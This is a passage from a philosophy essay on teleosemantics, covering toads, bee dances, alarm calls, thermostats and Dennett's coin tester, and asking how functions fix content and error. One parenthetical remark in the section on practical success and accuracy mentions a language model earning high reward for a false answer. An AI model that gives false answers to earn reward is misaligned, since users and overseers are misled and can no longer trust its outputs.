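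A sceptic might ask why the rule is "the same angle" rather than "the same angle, except that 40 degrees stands for 90", since every successful dance so far fits both. Bergman discusses a similar rule for the frog, under which its signal means "an insect" until some future date and "a pellet" after that. He thinks teleosemanticists may insist that past and present cases be similar in a natural way, which excludes artificial rules like these. Many other philosophical problems require the same distinction between natural and artificial similarities, so it isn't teleosemanticists' particular job to explain it.

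Manolo Martínez raises a less artificial problem. Suppose a speck flies past too fast for any toad to catch. We may want to say that the resulting signal has a content, but no rule could explain success here because the toad cannot succeed. Several rules that assign the same contents to signals about slower specks also assign different contents to this one. A mapping rule gives new signals definite contents where the mechanism could have succeeded, but it is less clear that it does so where success was impossible.

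### Describing and directing at once

Someone can use a grocery list as a shopping list or as an inventory of what they have bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, takes this example from Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. A descriptive representation has a truth condition. A directive one has a condition that its user is supposed to bring about, so it can be carried out or not, but it can't be true or false.

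Millikan thinks that the simplest representations are both descriptive and directive. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in *Doctor Dolittle*. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call's function is to make the chicks come and eat, so it has directive content. It performs this function only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has the descriptive content that there is food here now. The bee's dance likewise represents both where the nectar is and where to fly, and the toad's signal is plausibly of the same type.

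Such a call is more primitive than a belief plus a desire. It leads straight to action, and the place where the hen calls determines where the chick goes. The chick doesn't have to infer that it should go there from a belief that there is food by the hen and a desire to eat. An animal can use purely descriptive representations only if it can combine them with its goals, which requires at least some practical reasoning.

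Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan can't confine this double content to simple signals. On her theory, as he describes it, every representation stands between a producer and a consumer. Some condition always explains the consumer's past successes, so every representation describes something. Every representation is also supposed to help the consumer have some effect. If that is enough for directive content, then every representation also directs something, and purely descriptive beliefs and purely directive orders are impossible. Yet pushmi-pullyu representations were attractive partly because they might explain how the pure kinds arose.

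One response is that only states tied to a particular action have directive content, so a belief that can lead to many different actions would be purely descriptive. Artiga objects that a state's descriptive content depends on what its consumer needs in order to have its effects. If the state isn't supposed to help bring about any particular effects, he says, nothing determines what it describes.

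Millikan replied that Artiga had misunderstood her position and left out central features of it. His definition of content does omit the mapping rule. Her 1995 paper also defines directive representations more narrowly than he does, counting a representation as directive only if it has the function of guiding its users to produce the condition it represents. Her example of a descriptive representation is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. The belief has effects in both cases, but it doesn't represent staying dry or a conclusion about Susan as something to be done. Both uses go well only if the umbrella is in the closet. So a state can have a definite truth condition without being tied to one action or a short list of them, which seems to answer Artiga's argument, at least for beliefs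 with many uses.

### Too many contents for one toad

Fodor's main objection to teleosemantics is that functions are too indefinite to determine content. Suppose that all the flies around some pond, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful to the local toads as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the signal's function as detecting either one, and selection favours neither description. If the signal's content depends on which description we prefer, it isn't a fact about the toad.

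The choice determines what counts as a mistake. The table shows whether the signal is true on each of three readings, depending on what sets it off. The last two cases would occur only in a toad with brain damage.

| What sets off the signal | "Something small, dark and moving" | "A fly" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | True | True | True |
| A lead pellet | True | False | False |
| A fly with no food value | True | True | False |
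| A large, pale piece of meat | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

Around Fodor's pond only the first case ever occurs, so the toads' record of success fits all three readings. Asking what would have happened if the flies had been different does not single out one reading. If the flies had contained no nourishment, snapping at them would not have spread, so nourishment is part of the explanation and the kind of insect is not. But snapping would also not have spread if the flies had been large and pale, because the toads would not have snapped at them. The flies' visibility to toads and their nourishment both explain why there are toads that snap.

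Neander describes a population of antelopes in which a change in the shape of haemoglobin increased oxygen uptake. This let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found better summer pasture and became healthier. Selection favoured the new shape for all of these effects. The toad's signal also has a chain of useful effects, and each link in the chain suggests a different content, so the problem would arise even if flies and specks didn't perfectly coincide.

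Each of the main theories has a principle for choosing a link. Neander chooses what the producer is sensitive to, Millikan what the consumer needs, and Papineau what the prey-catching system is specifically for. Nicholas Agar includes every property that played a causal role, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving food". Martínez chooses the natural kind that explains why the useful and visible properties go together, which gives something like "fly". Fodor was wrong if he meant that no theory based on functions could give a single answer. But these theories give different answers for the same toad, and we can't tell from its history which theory to believe.

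Their supporters therefore appeal to what contents are supposed to explain. Neander wants contents that help explain how vision works, and small, dark, moving things suit that purpose. Carolyn Price wants contents that make sense of behaviour. She defends Millikan's reading of the kimu because avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. If both aims are legitimate, it may be a mistake to expect a single content to serve both.

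Some teleosemanticists accept this. Daniel Dennett thinks indeterminacy in such cases does no harm. Papineau once thought the frog's signal was indeterminate, but changed his mind when he saw how specific functions could settle what it meant. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, concedes that it is often unclear what selection has favoured, but says that doubts about whether a toad's signal means "fly" or "food" don't spread to every other state an animal has.

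Bergman offers the most detailed defence. He calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets its conditions for having two or more contents. Such a theory can still limit what the representation means. The toad's signal may mean "speck" or "insect", but no history of successful snapping makes it mean that the moon is full. He also points out that the candidates are compatible. The signal raises both the probability that there is a speck and the probability that there is an insect, and if most specks in the toad's environment are insects, snapping makes sense on either reading. It would be much worse if the candidates were "insect" and "no insect".

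On his view, each candidate sets a separate standard, and a signal that meets it resembles the ancestral successes in one way. A signal set off by a fly resembles them more fully than one set off by a pellet. Correctness therefore comes in degrees, and the pellet signal is correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

This is harder to accept for truth, which most philosophers regard as all or nothing. Bergman suggests that a representation's correctness may differ from truth, which may belong only to its candidate contents. He admits that anyone who holds this view still has to explain how we manage to call sentences true. We could instead borrow from theories of vagueness and call a signal true if it is true on every candidate content, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. In the table, the healthy fly would then make the signal true, the hand would make it false,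 and the three cases in between would make it neither. There would still be clear cases of error, but the pellet, which most people would have called a mistake, would no longer be one of them.

Bergman has also argued that the frog's indeterminacy need not extend to human beliefs. Papineau's reply about the kimu suggests one reason. A toad can do only one thing with its signal, but someone who believes that there is a fly on the wall may swat it, photograph it or look up its species. Looking up its species will fail if the thing on the wall is a pellet, but all three can still succeed if it is a fly that nobody could eat.

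## Is failing to perform a function the same as being false?

Even if everyone agreed that the toad's signal is supposed to occur when there is a fly, a critic could say that a signal set off by a pellet has only failed to do its job, like a stalled heart, and that calling it false adds nothing. This criticism relies on a distinction the philosopher John Haugeland drew in 1998 between functioning properly as an information carrier and getting things right (quoted in Mann and Pain, 2021, *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*).

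Being false is different from malfunctioning, because a mechanism in good order sometimes produces a false signal and a broken one sometimes produces a true signal.

### An alarm that works and is usually wrong

Imagine a small animal that runs for cover when it hears a rustle in the grass. Running uses 1 unit of energy, and getting caught is as bad as losing 100. Assume that running always saves the animal, and that staying put when a predator is there always gets it caught. If the probability that a rustle comes from a predator is p, the average loss is 100p units from staying put and 1 unit from running. So running is better whenever p is above 1 percent.

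Now suppose p is 2 percent. Out of 1,000 rustles, 20 come from predators and 980 from wind and mice. An animal that never ran would lose 2,000 units, and one that always ran would lose 1,000, so selection will favour a mechanism that sounds an internal alarm at every rustle. If the alarm means that a predator is nearby, 98 percent of alarms are false, yet the mechanism is doing exactly what it was selected to do.

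Cockroaches seem to have an alarm like this. They have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that are sensitive to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach takes evasive action. Artiga (2013) uses this example in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* to argue that teleosemantics can accommodate most kinds of systematic error. He thinks the firing means something like "there is a predator around", and that this is probably false most of the time.

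Conversely, a broken mechanism can produce a true alarm by luck. Suppose an injury has cut the link between the animal's ears and its alarm, which now goes off at random. If it goes off just as a fox is creeping up, the alarm is true. Millikan holds that a theory of content should explain this kind of accidental correctness as well as misrepresentation.

Haugeland thought that biology could not make sense of a system that works properly and still misinforms. *Normativity* (Toribio 2008) quotes his example of a bird species that evolved where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The birds have a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and makes the birds avoid them. Suppose a healthy bird rejects one of the few yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland says we have no grounds for claiming that the bird took it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response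 can mean only whatever triggers that response in normal birds under normal conditions.

Haugeland also denied that a whole species could be wrong. Suppose the birds' detector also responds to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, and that butterflies with this pattern are generally edible. All the birds reject them, generation after generation. He thought we could call this a limitation of the birds' design, but couldn't say that they mistake the stripes for yellow.

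### Truth as the condition for normal success

Haugeland's argument depends on the premise that a response means whatever normally triggers it. This premise does not hold on Millikan's consumer-based theory, where a signal's truth condition is the condition under which its consumer succeeds in the historically normal way, whatever triggers the signal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with beavers. A beaver slaps the water with its tail when there is danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger at the place and time of the slap, so a slap without danger is false, even if the beaver has perfect eyesight.

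Similarly, running helps the small animal only on the 20 occasions in 1,000 when there is a predator, so the alarm means that there is a predator. The other 980 alarms are a cost that the benefits of the 20 outweigh. Avoiding butterflies helped the birds only when the butterflies were poisonous, so the birds' signal means "poisonous". It is false of a harmless yellow butterfly, and it is false of an edible striped one in every bird in every generation. (A bird that eats a rare poisonous orange butterfly is a harder case, because its detector produces no signal. The bird has misrepresented the butterfly only if the absence of a signal also counts as a signal.)

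Neander's producer-based theory counts fewer signals as false. On her theory the birds' signal would mean "yellow", so a harmless yellow butterfly would make the signal true. But she could still treat the response to stripes as a mistake, since selection presumably favoured the detector for responding to yellow, and its response to stripes was an unhelpful side effect.

Millikan's definition has to mention the normal way of succeeding because a consumer can also succeed by accident. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, borrows an example from Millikan. A chameleon fails to match what it is sitting on, and a passer-by who feels sorry for it moves it to a surface it does match. The chameleon's pigment mechanism has performed its function, but not in the way its ancestors' mechanisms did. The table shows how the state of the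 mechanism, the truth of the alarm and the fate of the animal can vary separately.

| What happens | The mechanism | The alarm | The animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fox rustles the grass and the animal runs | Works properly | True | Escapes in the normal way |
| The wind rustles the grass and the animal runs | Works properly | False | Wastes energy |
| A damaged alarm goes off at random as a fox arrives | Is broken | True | Escapes by luck |
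| A fox rustles the grass and the animal runs, but trips | Works properly | True | Gets caught |
| The wind rustles the grass, the animal runs, and a fox reaches the empty spot an hour later | Works properly | False | Escapes by luck |

So Haugeland was wrong that biology can't describe a system that works properly and still misinforms. But one could object that Millikan's theory gets the alarm's meaning wrong. Perhaps the alarm means that there is at least a 1 percent chance of a predator, in which case all 1,000 alarms are true. A defender of Millikan can answer that running saved earlier animals only when there really was a predator, not when there was merely a chance of one. That explains the individual escapes, but to explain why the animals run at every rustle, including the faint ones, we have to mention the chance of a predator, so the other reading is not unreasonable. Millikan can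 accommodate part of this point, because she thinks that simple signals both describe a situation and direct a response to it. Running can be a good policy at a risk of 2 percent even if most of the alarms that lead to it are false.

### Practical success and accuracy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge treats biological explanations, which concern function, as different in kind from psychological explanations, which centre on accuracy. He objects to teleosemantics on the grounds that selection favours practical success rather than accuracy. If so, it is unclear how a history of selection could give a state a standard of accuracy.

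The alarm shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose some of the animals have a more careful alarm, which goes off at only 10 of the 1,000 rustles, and that 9 of the 10 come from predators. Its alarms are 90 percent true, compared with 2 percent for the jumpy alarm. But it misses 11 predators. Its owner loses 10 units by running and 1,100 by getting caught, 1,110 in all, whereas the owner of the jumpy alarm loses 1,000. Selection therefore favours the far less accurate mechanism. (The same gap opens when a language model earns high reward for a false answer.)

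Millikan claims that the truth of particular alarms explains particular successes, not that selection always favours accurate mechanisms. This case would refute the second claim. Each true alarm saves the animal 99 units, the 100 it would have lost minus the 1 it uses by running, and each false alarm wastes 1. The jumpy alarm and the careful alarm have the same truth condition, but the jumpy one is true less often and is still more useful. A theory that equated accuracy with usefulness couldn't describe the case this way.

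In some circumstances, accuracy and usefulness also go together. Mann and Pain point to recent work by Levinstein and Martínez that tries to derive norms of accuracy from practical norms. Such a derivation might start by giving the animal a second use for its alarm. Suppose it also has to decide whether to abandon its burrow, which loses it 50 units but prevents a loss of 100 if there is a predator. Abandoning the burrow is worthwhile only if the chance of a predator is above 50 percent, so an alarm that is right 2 percent of the time is no use for this decision. A state that varied with the actual chance of a predator could guide both decisions. The more uses a state has, the more the animal benefits if it fits the facts. This doesn't prove that accuracy is what the state is for, but it suggests that the gap between accuracy and usefulness in Burge's objection is widest for states with only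 one use.

Burge also objects that teleosemantics attributes representations to too many things. He thinks a theory should attribute a representation to a system only if doing so helps explain something in a distinctively psychological way. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations, and Shea's seems to imply that many plants and bacteria do. Burge thinks attributing representations to such simple organisms clearly explains nothing.

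Artiga accepts that simple organisms have representations, and argues that Burge's case against this begs the question. Others have made teleosemantics more restrictive. Peter Schulte suggests adopting Burge's criterion that perception begins with constancy mechanisms. These keep track of a thing's real size or colour, for example, while the image on the retina changes with distance or lighting. Patrick Butlin requires the consumer to have separate processes for generating behaviour and for coordinating it with the environment. If Schulte is right, an alarm that goes off at any rustle is presumably neither true nor false, and its failures are only failures of function. Having a function and a consumer would then not be enough for having a truth condition, at least in perception.

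Millikan replies that neither Burge nor Michael Rescorla, who has a similar objection, says what else a state needs in order to have a truth condition. This is a fair reply to Rescorla, who says only that the burden of proof is on the other side. Schulte thinks it is not entirely fair to Burge, partly because Burge regards content as something for psychology to explain. Burge also specifies, with his constancy criterion, at least one thing that a simple alarm lacks.

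### Directed at something, but not true or false

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much more of teleosemantics than Burge does. They agree that selection can explain how a frog's inner state comes to be directed at flies, and how the state can fail, but they deny that this makes the state true or false. They argue that a state can have the function of guiding an animal's responses to flies without having the function of representing that "things stand thus and so". They call the difficulty of getting from the first function to the second the hard problem of content. They conclude that basic minds have no content, and that content depends on social practices such as making claims.

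Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin demand two different things of a state, that it be capable of truth and falsity and that it present its object in a particular way, which is called intensionality. Suppose Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died, and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved local eccentric, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. His two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, but they affect him differently because they present the man differently.

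Fred's two beliefs about the same man have the same truth condition, so a theory can give that condition without explaining how the beliefs differ. Millikan explains the difference with unicepts, mental structures that collect information about one thing and help a person recognise it again. On her account, Fred has two unicepts for the man without knowing it, so his beliefs differ in their vehicles (the structures that carry the content) but not in the content itself. One can agree that being true or false doesn't require a special way of presenting things without accepting unicepts.

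Mann and Pain argue that Hutto and Myin misunderstand where truth conditions come from. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but it would be a mistake to think that a correlation becomes a truth condition whenever something has the function of correlating. Some versions of teleosemantics, including Neander's and Dretske's, may be open to this criticism. On Millikan's theory, though, the producer and consumer of a signal evolved together, and their cooperation determines what the signal is supposed to correspond to, so an individual signal can fail to correspond to it. Tree rings can mislead someone who reads them badly, but they can't be false because no one is supposed to act on them.

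This seems a good reply to the demand for intensionality, although Neander can't use it, because she wants her theory to meet that demand. But Hutto and Myin also follow Fodor in arguing that selection can't single out one description of what a state is about. "Twain" and "Clemens" apply to the same man, but "small, dark, moving thing" applies to a pellet and "fly" doesn't. Choosing between those last two descriptions means choosing between truth conditions, so this part of the objection is the indeterminacy problem again, and separating truth from intensionality doesn't solve it.

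Mann and Pain also suspect that, without the demand for intensionality, the dispute would be about words. Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan that the frog's visual system and its reflexes evolved together, that the visual system signals to the reflexes, and that the signal has to correspond to a fly for the snap to succeed. They even use functions to explain what it is for the signal to go wrong, but they refuse to call it false. If they and Millikan agree on everything else, it is hard to see what fact about frogs could show which of them is right.

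Haugeland raised an objection to social theories of content. A community can endorse a false claim, so following its practices correctly can't be the same as telling the truth. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes him as insisting that people could make their claims properly "and still get their objects wrong". So anyone who derives truth from social practices also has to explain how something can work as it should and still be false.

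### Getting things wrong every time

Mendelovici argues that teleosemantics allows for too little error. By her definition, an organism reliably misrepresents a property if it repeatedly uses a representation of that property in the same kinds of circumstances and is wrong every time. If nothing really has a colour, as some philosophers believe, then every experience of a tomato as red is false, although ripe tomatoes regularly cause such experiences. The small animal's alarm doesn't meet her definition, because it is sometimes true.

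Artiga describes cases where every use of a signal is false. Suppose a toad grows up in a laboratory where the only small, dark, moving things are food pellets. If its signal means "fly", it misrepresents the pellets all its life. If flies became extinct, every toad would misrepresent whatever it snapped at. Mendelovici replies that such errors wouldn't last. If snapping at pellets kept toads alive for enough generations, selection would favour the signal because of pellets, and on the teleosemantic account the signal would come to represent them. Artiga agrees, but adds that this could take centuries.

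They also agree that teleosemantics can't allow a basic representation to be useful, stable over many generations and reliably caused by the same things, yet false every time throughout its history. Mendelovici calls these clean cases of reliable misrepresentation. The theory rules them out because it bases a representation's content on the conditions in which the representation was useful, so the representation has to be true in those conditions. It still allows frequent error. In the alarm example, selection would have favoured running only if more than 1 percent of past alarms had been true, so almost 99 percent could have been false.

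Artiga doesn't see why this should count against the theory. If a representation represents whatever explains its selection, then of course it can't represent something else. He thinks Mendelovici's objection merely restates the theory. She replies that an obvious consequence of a theory can still be a bad one, and gives two reasons to think this one is bad.

One example is the feeling that an object is heavy. This feeling helps us tell objects apart and recognise them again, but it also leads people to expect that something hard to lift on the Earth will be hard to lift on the moon. A natural explanation is that we experience weight as belonging to the object alone, when it depends on the object's relation to other things, such as the planet it is on. If so, the feeling is always false, even though it is always useful. Mendelovici claims only that a theory of representation shouldn't rule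 out this explanation in advance, not that it is correct. A teleosemanticist could answer that the feeling means only "hard to lift here", which is usually true, and that people make the mistake when they infer that the object would also be hard to lift on the moon.

Her other reason is that teleosemantics makes it too easy to prove that colours exist. We know by introspection that we represent redness, and we can find out that these experiences are useful to us. If the theory is right, it follows that some things are or were red, and we can conclude this without examining a tomato or any other object. Artiga answers that introspection doesn't tell us which property an experience of red represents, and that science has to find out which property explains why we have such experiences. It might be a way of reflecting light, for instance, and tomatoes do reflect light. Mendelovici thinks this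 is too sceptical about introspection. She adds that we can tell what we represent from our inferences, such as that something red isn't also green.

Artiga's claim that the objection just restates the theory is not convincing, since any theory could defend itself that way. His other answer is better, but it implies that people can be badly wrong about what their own experiences represent. The problem is also limited to basic representations, as Mendelovici herself says. Suppose villagers have for centuries kept their children away from a whirlpool by telling them that a monster lives in it. The belief is useful, stable and false. Teleosemantics can allow for this if the belief's content comes from the concepts of a monster and a whirlpool rather than from whatever made the belief useful.

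### Mistakes that someone should have avoided

Toribio agrees that Haugeland's birds can be wrong without malfunctioning. She compares them with someone who falls because an optical illusion makes the twelve steps outside the front door look like ten. The person's eyes and brain are working as they should, but the person has misrepresented the number of steps. She calls this mindless misrepresentation and thinks teleosemantics can explain it.

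Toribio thinks teleosemantics can't explain a more serious kind of error. Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet he asserts that St Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons, and he can see for himself that they don't support what he said. He should have done better, but it would be absurd to say this of a bird. Toribio compares this difference to the one in criminal law between committing a forbidden act and being guilty of a crime, since a sane person can sometimes be excused because of ignorance.

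Haugeland's account of truth is similar. He thinks that only someone committed to the consistency of things can represent them as they objectively are. We can determine a butterfly's colour by looking at it, using a colorimeter or analysing its cells, and if the results conflict, we conclude that something has gone wrong. The birds have only their detector and no such commitment. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland never shows that this commitment couldn't consist of functions, perhaps ones that come from learning or culture. They are right, but their reply doesn't explain how such functions would work.

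Toribio also points out that Joe's assertion would be false even if he never had anything to do with these cities. This is a problem for a theory that explains truth by successful action. Teleosemanticists can answer that a sentence, like a bee's dance at a new angle, gets its truth condition from a rule that explains the success of other sentences. They would still have to show how such a rule covers comparing the sizes of cities that the speaker will never visit. But whether Joe's assertion is false doesn't depend on whether he is to blame for it. If he had repeated a misprinted almanac's claim that St Louis was larger than London, his assertion would still be false, though nobody could blame him for it.

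## Does a thermostat represent the temperature, or do only its makers and users?

Philosophers agree about how a thermostat works, who made it and why. If they still disagree about whether it represents anything, it must be because their theories of representation differ.

### A warm strip in a cold room

A simple thermostat on a living-room wall contains a strip made of two metals, one of which expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends. Someone has set the dial to 20 degrees. When the strip is cooler than this, it touches an electrical contact and completes a circuit that turns on the boiler. When it is warmer, it bends away from the contact and the boiler stays off.

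If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the lamp may warm the strip to 24 degrees while the room is at 17, and the heating will stay off. An electrician would find no fault with the thermostat, because the metals have expanded as usual and the switch is open, as it should be when the strip is at 24 degrees. But the people in the room are cold, and they would naturally say that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong.

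The open switch is true if it means that the strip is at 20 degrees or above, but false if it means that the room is. A pure correlation theory supports the first reading, because when the switch in a working thermostat is open, the strip is always warm but the room is sometimes cold. So on this theory there is no error, just as there was none when someone mistook a cow for a horse at night.

Dretske, who used a thermostat as an example, argued that the strip is used in the switch because its bending indicates the room's temperature, and that this gives it the function of indicating that temperature. On this view, the open switch misrepresents the room. Neander's theory gives the same result if we let design stand in for natural selection. The thermostat responds to the room's temperature by responding to the strip's, much as a toad responds to specks by responding to images on its retina.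 On Millikan's theory, the boiler is the consumer. Leaving the boiler off has kept rooms at the right temperature only when they were already warm enough, so an open switch means that the room is warm enough.

These theories differ about the toad because its eyes detect a dark speck but its stomach needs food. In the thermostat, the air temperature is both what normally bends the strip and what the boiler is supposed to control, so the lamp causes an error on all of them. They may still differ about how precisely the strip represents the temperature. The strip bends gradually as the temperature changes, so on Dretske's theory its present curve plausibly means that the room is at 24. But the boiler responds only to whether the switch is open or closed, so on Millikan's theory the content is just that the room is at 20 or above. If the room were at 21 and the lamp warmed the strip to 28, the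 strip would be seven degrees out on Dretske's theory but correct on Millikan's.

The strip's own temperature explains why the switch is open, but only the room's temperature explains why anyone put a thermostat on the wall. That is a reason to think the strip is about the room's temperature, though someone could still insist that it is about its own and that we add the room ourselves. Dennett discusses a similar choice in animals. Many animals, from fish to humans, have wiring that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that they have it because hardly anything in nature produces such a pattern except another animal facing you. "There is a symmetrical pattern on the retina" describes what sets off the wiring, but "someone is looking at you" explains why so many animals have it.

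### Is a switch a representation?

All this assumes that the thermostat represents something. Dennett thinks it does, in a very undemanding sense. On his account, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He wants to exclude things like lecterns, where treating the object as an agent predicts nothing we didn't already know. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put. With a thermostat, someone who knows nothing about metals can predict that opening a window in January will bring the heating on, because the thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and will "believe" that it is colder.

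Dennett admits that it is too much to credit a thermostat with beliefs about rooms and boilers. It has no concept of heat, and the same control mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But he imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and its states become more specifically about heat and about its particular room. Dennett thinks representation does not suddenly begin at any point in this series.

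We can't tell from this approach alone whether the lamp has caused a mistake. Whether we say the thermostat believes that the room is warm or that the strip is warm, we predict that the heating will stay off. To choose between these descriptions, we have to ask what the thermostat is for, as Dennett himself does with the symmetry detectors.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. Roughly, we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this brings together cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. A dog may scratch at the door, bark or fetch its lead, and its desire to go out explains all three. A thermostat fails the test because one mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

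William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, makes a related complaint about much of cognitive science. His "job description challenge" is that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it functions as one in the system that contains it. A theory of content doesn't meet this challenge, because it explains what a state means only if we already assume it is a representation. Scientists often call a state a representation because it reliably responds to something and then causes something else. Ramsey thinks such states are only relay circuits. The immune system reliably responds to infections, for example, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. *Representation Re-construed* discusses other consequences Ramsey considers absurd, such as that a gun's firing pin would be a representation.

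The thermostat seems to be a good example of what Ramsey has in mind. The lamp warmed the strip, the strip bent, the circuit stayed open and the boiler didn't come on. This explains why the room is cold without using the word "represents". In his review of Ramsey's book, Mark Sprevak describes the next step of the argument, that scientists could call such states relays or dispositions instead and carry on their work much as before.

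One could reply that the relay story covers only one kind of thermostat. Others use an expanding gas or an electronic sensor, and work through different steps. But all of them keep a room at the right temperature as long as their states match its actual temperature, and fail when something like a lamp upsets the match. That is a useful generalisation, but Ramsey can accept it and call the match a correlation. We can also say that guns with different mechanisms are all dangerous if they can go off when nobody has pulled the trigger, without attributing content to any of their parts.

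On the liberal view of representation, as Artiga (2026) describes it, even states as simple as detectors can be genuine representations. A detector typically responds to a very specific stimulus and has a particular effect downstream. Critics object that this view makes the idea of representation trivial. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward 2026) cites Robert Rupert's reply that a scientific notion of representation need not fit the everyday one. But Rupert counts detectors as representations when they are part of a cognitive system, so his reply doesn't obviously show that a thermostat represents the temperature.

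*Representation Re-construed* limits the liberal view in another way. It proposes that scientists attribute natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms, which would explain why they attribute them to cells in the eye but not to firing pins. This may well be how scientists use the word "representation", but then whether the strip naturally represents the room's temperature would depend, oddly, on whether we think of a thermostat as an organism.

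According to Ward, Ramsey counts the position of a compass needle among the things we ordinarily call representations. The needle responds reliably to a magnetic field, so something can respond reliably and still be a representation. The compass differs from the firing pin in that someone reads it. Some thermostats have a pointer attached to the strip. With the lamp on, the pointer is at 24, and anyone who reads it as the temperature of the room will be wrong. The same bend in the strip keeps the switch open, but nobody reads the switch. Ramsey's challenge is then to say why the boiler's response to the switch is enough like a person reading a pointer.

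### Where to draw the line

Millikan would answer that the boiler is a consumer, because it can do what it is supposed to do only if the switch matches the room. Requiring a consumer excludes tree rings, which no mechanism is supposed to act on, but it may not exclude firing pins. A gun is supposed to fire only when someone pulls the trigger, so if it goes off because someone dropped it, the pin's movement would seem to be false. The cartridge still does its own job of propelling the bullet, but that doesn't distinguish it from the boiler, which still does its own job of heating water when the room is already hot. In both cases, only the system as a whole fails. So having a consumer may be necessary for being a representation, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

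Another idea is that a representation must be separable from what stimulates it, though Ward points out that philosophers mean several things by this. Nico Orlandi, for example, requires that a state guide performance and be able to occur when the thing it represents is absent. The open switch passes this test if it represents a warm room, since the lamp can open it in a cold one, but fails if it represents a warm strip. So we have to know what the switch represents before we can use the test to find out whether it is a representation.

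Burge's idea of constancy avoids this problem to some extent. The thermostat lacks anything like our visual system's ability to track an object's real size, because any change in the strip's temperature changes its bend, whether or not the room has changed. But suppose we add a light sensor that estimates how much a nearby lamp has warmed the strip, and the room is at 17 degrees. With the lamp on, the strip is at 24 and the estimate is 7, so the device subtracts 7 and gets 17. With the lamp off, the strip is at 17 and the estimate is 0, so the result is still 17, and the boiler comes on in both cases. This device might also meet Shea's requirement that a system achieve its outcome in response to different inputs, which a thermostat with a single strip probably doesn't. It can also go wrong in a new way. If dust covers the light sensor while the lamp is on, the estimate drops to 0 and the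 result is 24.

If constancy is what matters, a cheap sensor may be enough to turn a relay into a representation. Some will therefore want a stricter test. Burge could also object that subtraction isn't perception, and Ward quotes him as saying that constancy can't serve as an independent criterion of perceptual representation.

Ward argues that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in the premotor cortex, for example, can make a monkey grasp something with different fingers or from different starting positions. A nerve cell that can only make one muscle contract is a mere trigger. The thermostat's closed switch can only turn on the boiler, so it is also a trigger. Millikan might say that the switch both describes the room as cold and directs the boiler to start, but on Ward's account it doesn't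 represent a directive. A controller that could warm the room by running the boiler, opening the blinds or starting a heat pump might have a state that represents the goal. Ward takes no position on whether detectors can describe things, so her argument leaves open whether the thermostat's switch describes the room.

Dretske suggested in 1986 that only learners have states with determinate content. This would exclude the simple thermostat, but it would also exclude the states that guide animals' unlearned behavior. Dennett's example is a newly hatched cuckoo, which looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to push them out. If a rat that has learned to press a lever has states about the lever, it seems arbitrary to say that nothing in the chick is about eggs.

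None of these tests gives a boundary that everyone has reason to accept, and a designer could make a thermostat pass several of them by adding a few parts. Ramsey seems right that calling the simple strip a representation explains very little. But a teleosemanticist who wants to exclude the strip needs a further condition, because the strip has a function and its failures can be described in the same way as a toad's. If we count the strip as a representation, we still have to ask where its standard of correctness comes from.

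### Assigned functions

Searle and Dretske both hold that a machine's content comes from the people who make or use it. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, calls Searle's argument one of the most influential against the claim that computers can think. According to Searle, our thoughts are about things in their own right, but a computer's states are about things only because of the people who programmed it.

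Dretske distinguishes natural functions, which don't depend on anyone's purposes, from functions that people assign. The strip's function is assigned. Suppose the factory had put the same strip in an electric iron, where its function would be to track the temperature of the metal it touches. It would bend the same way at 24 degrees, but that would not be an error. The strip's function depends on what the engineers decided, not on anything inside the strip, so Dretske concludes that it can be in error only in relation to what they wanted.

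The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that assigned functions like this one can't explain original content without circularity. An engineer who intends the strip to measure a room's temperature must already be able to think about rooms.

### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett accepts that the content of machines is borrowed, but thinks ours is too. He starts with a soft drink machine's coin tester, which he calls a two-bitser because "two bits" is American slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a US quarter, the tester normally goes into a state, Q, and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal disc also puts it into Q. He says we call this a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

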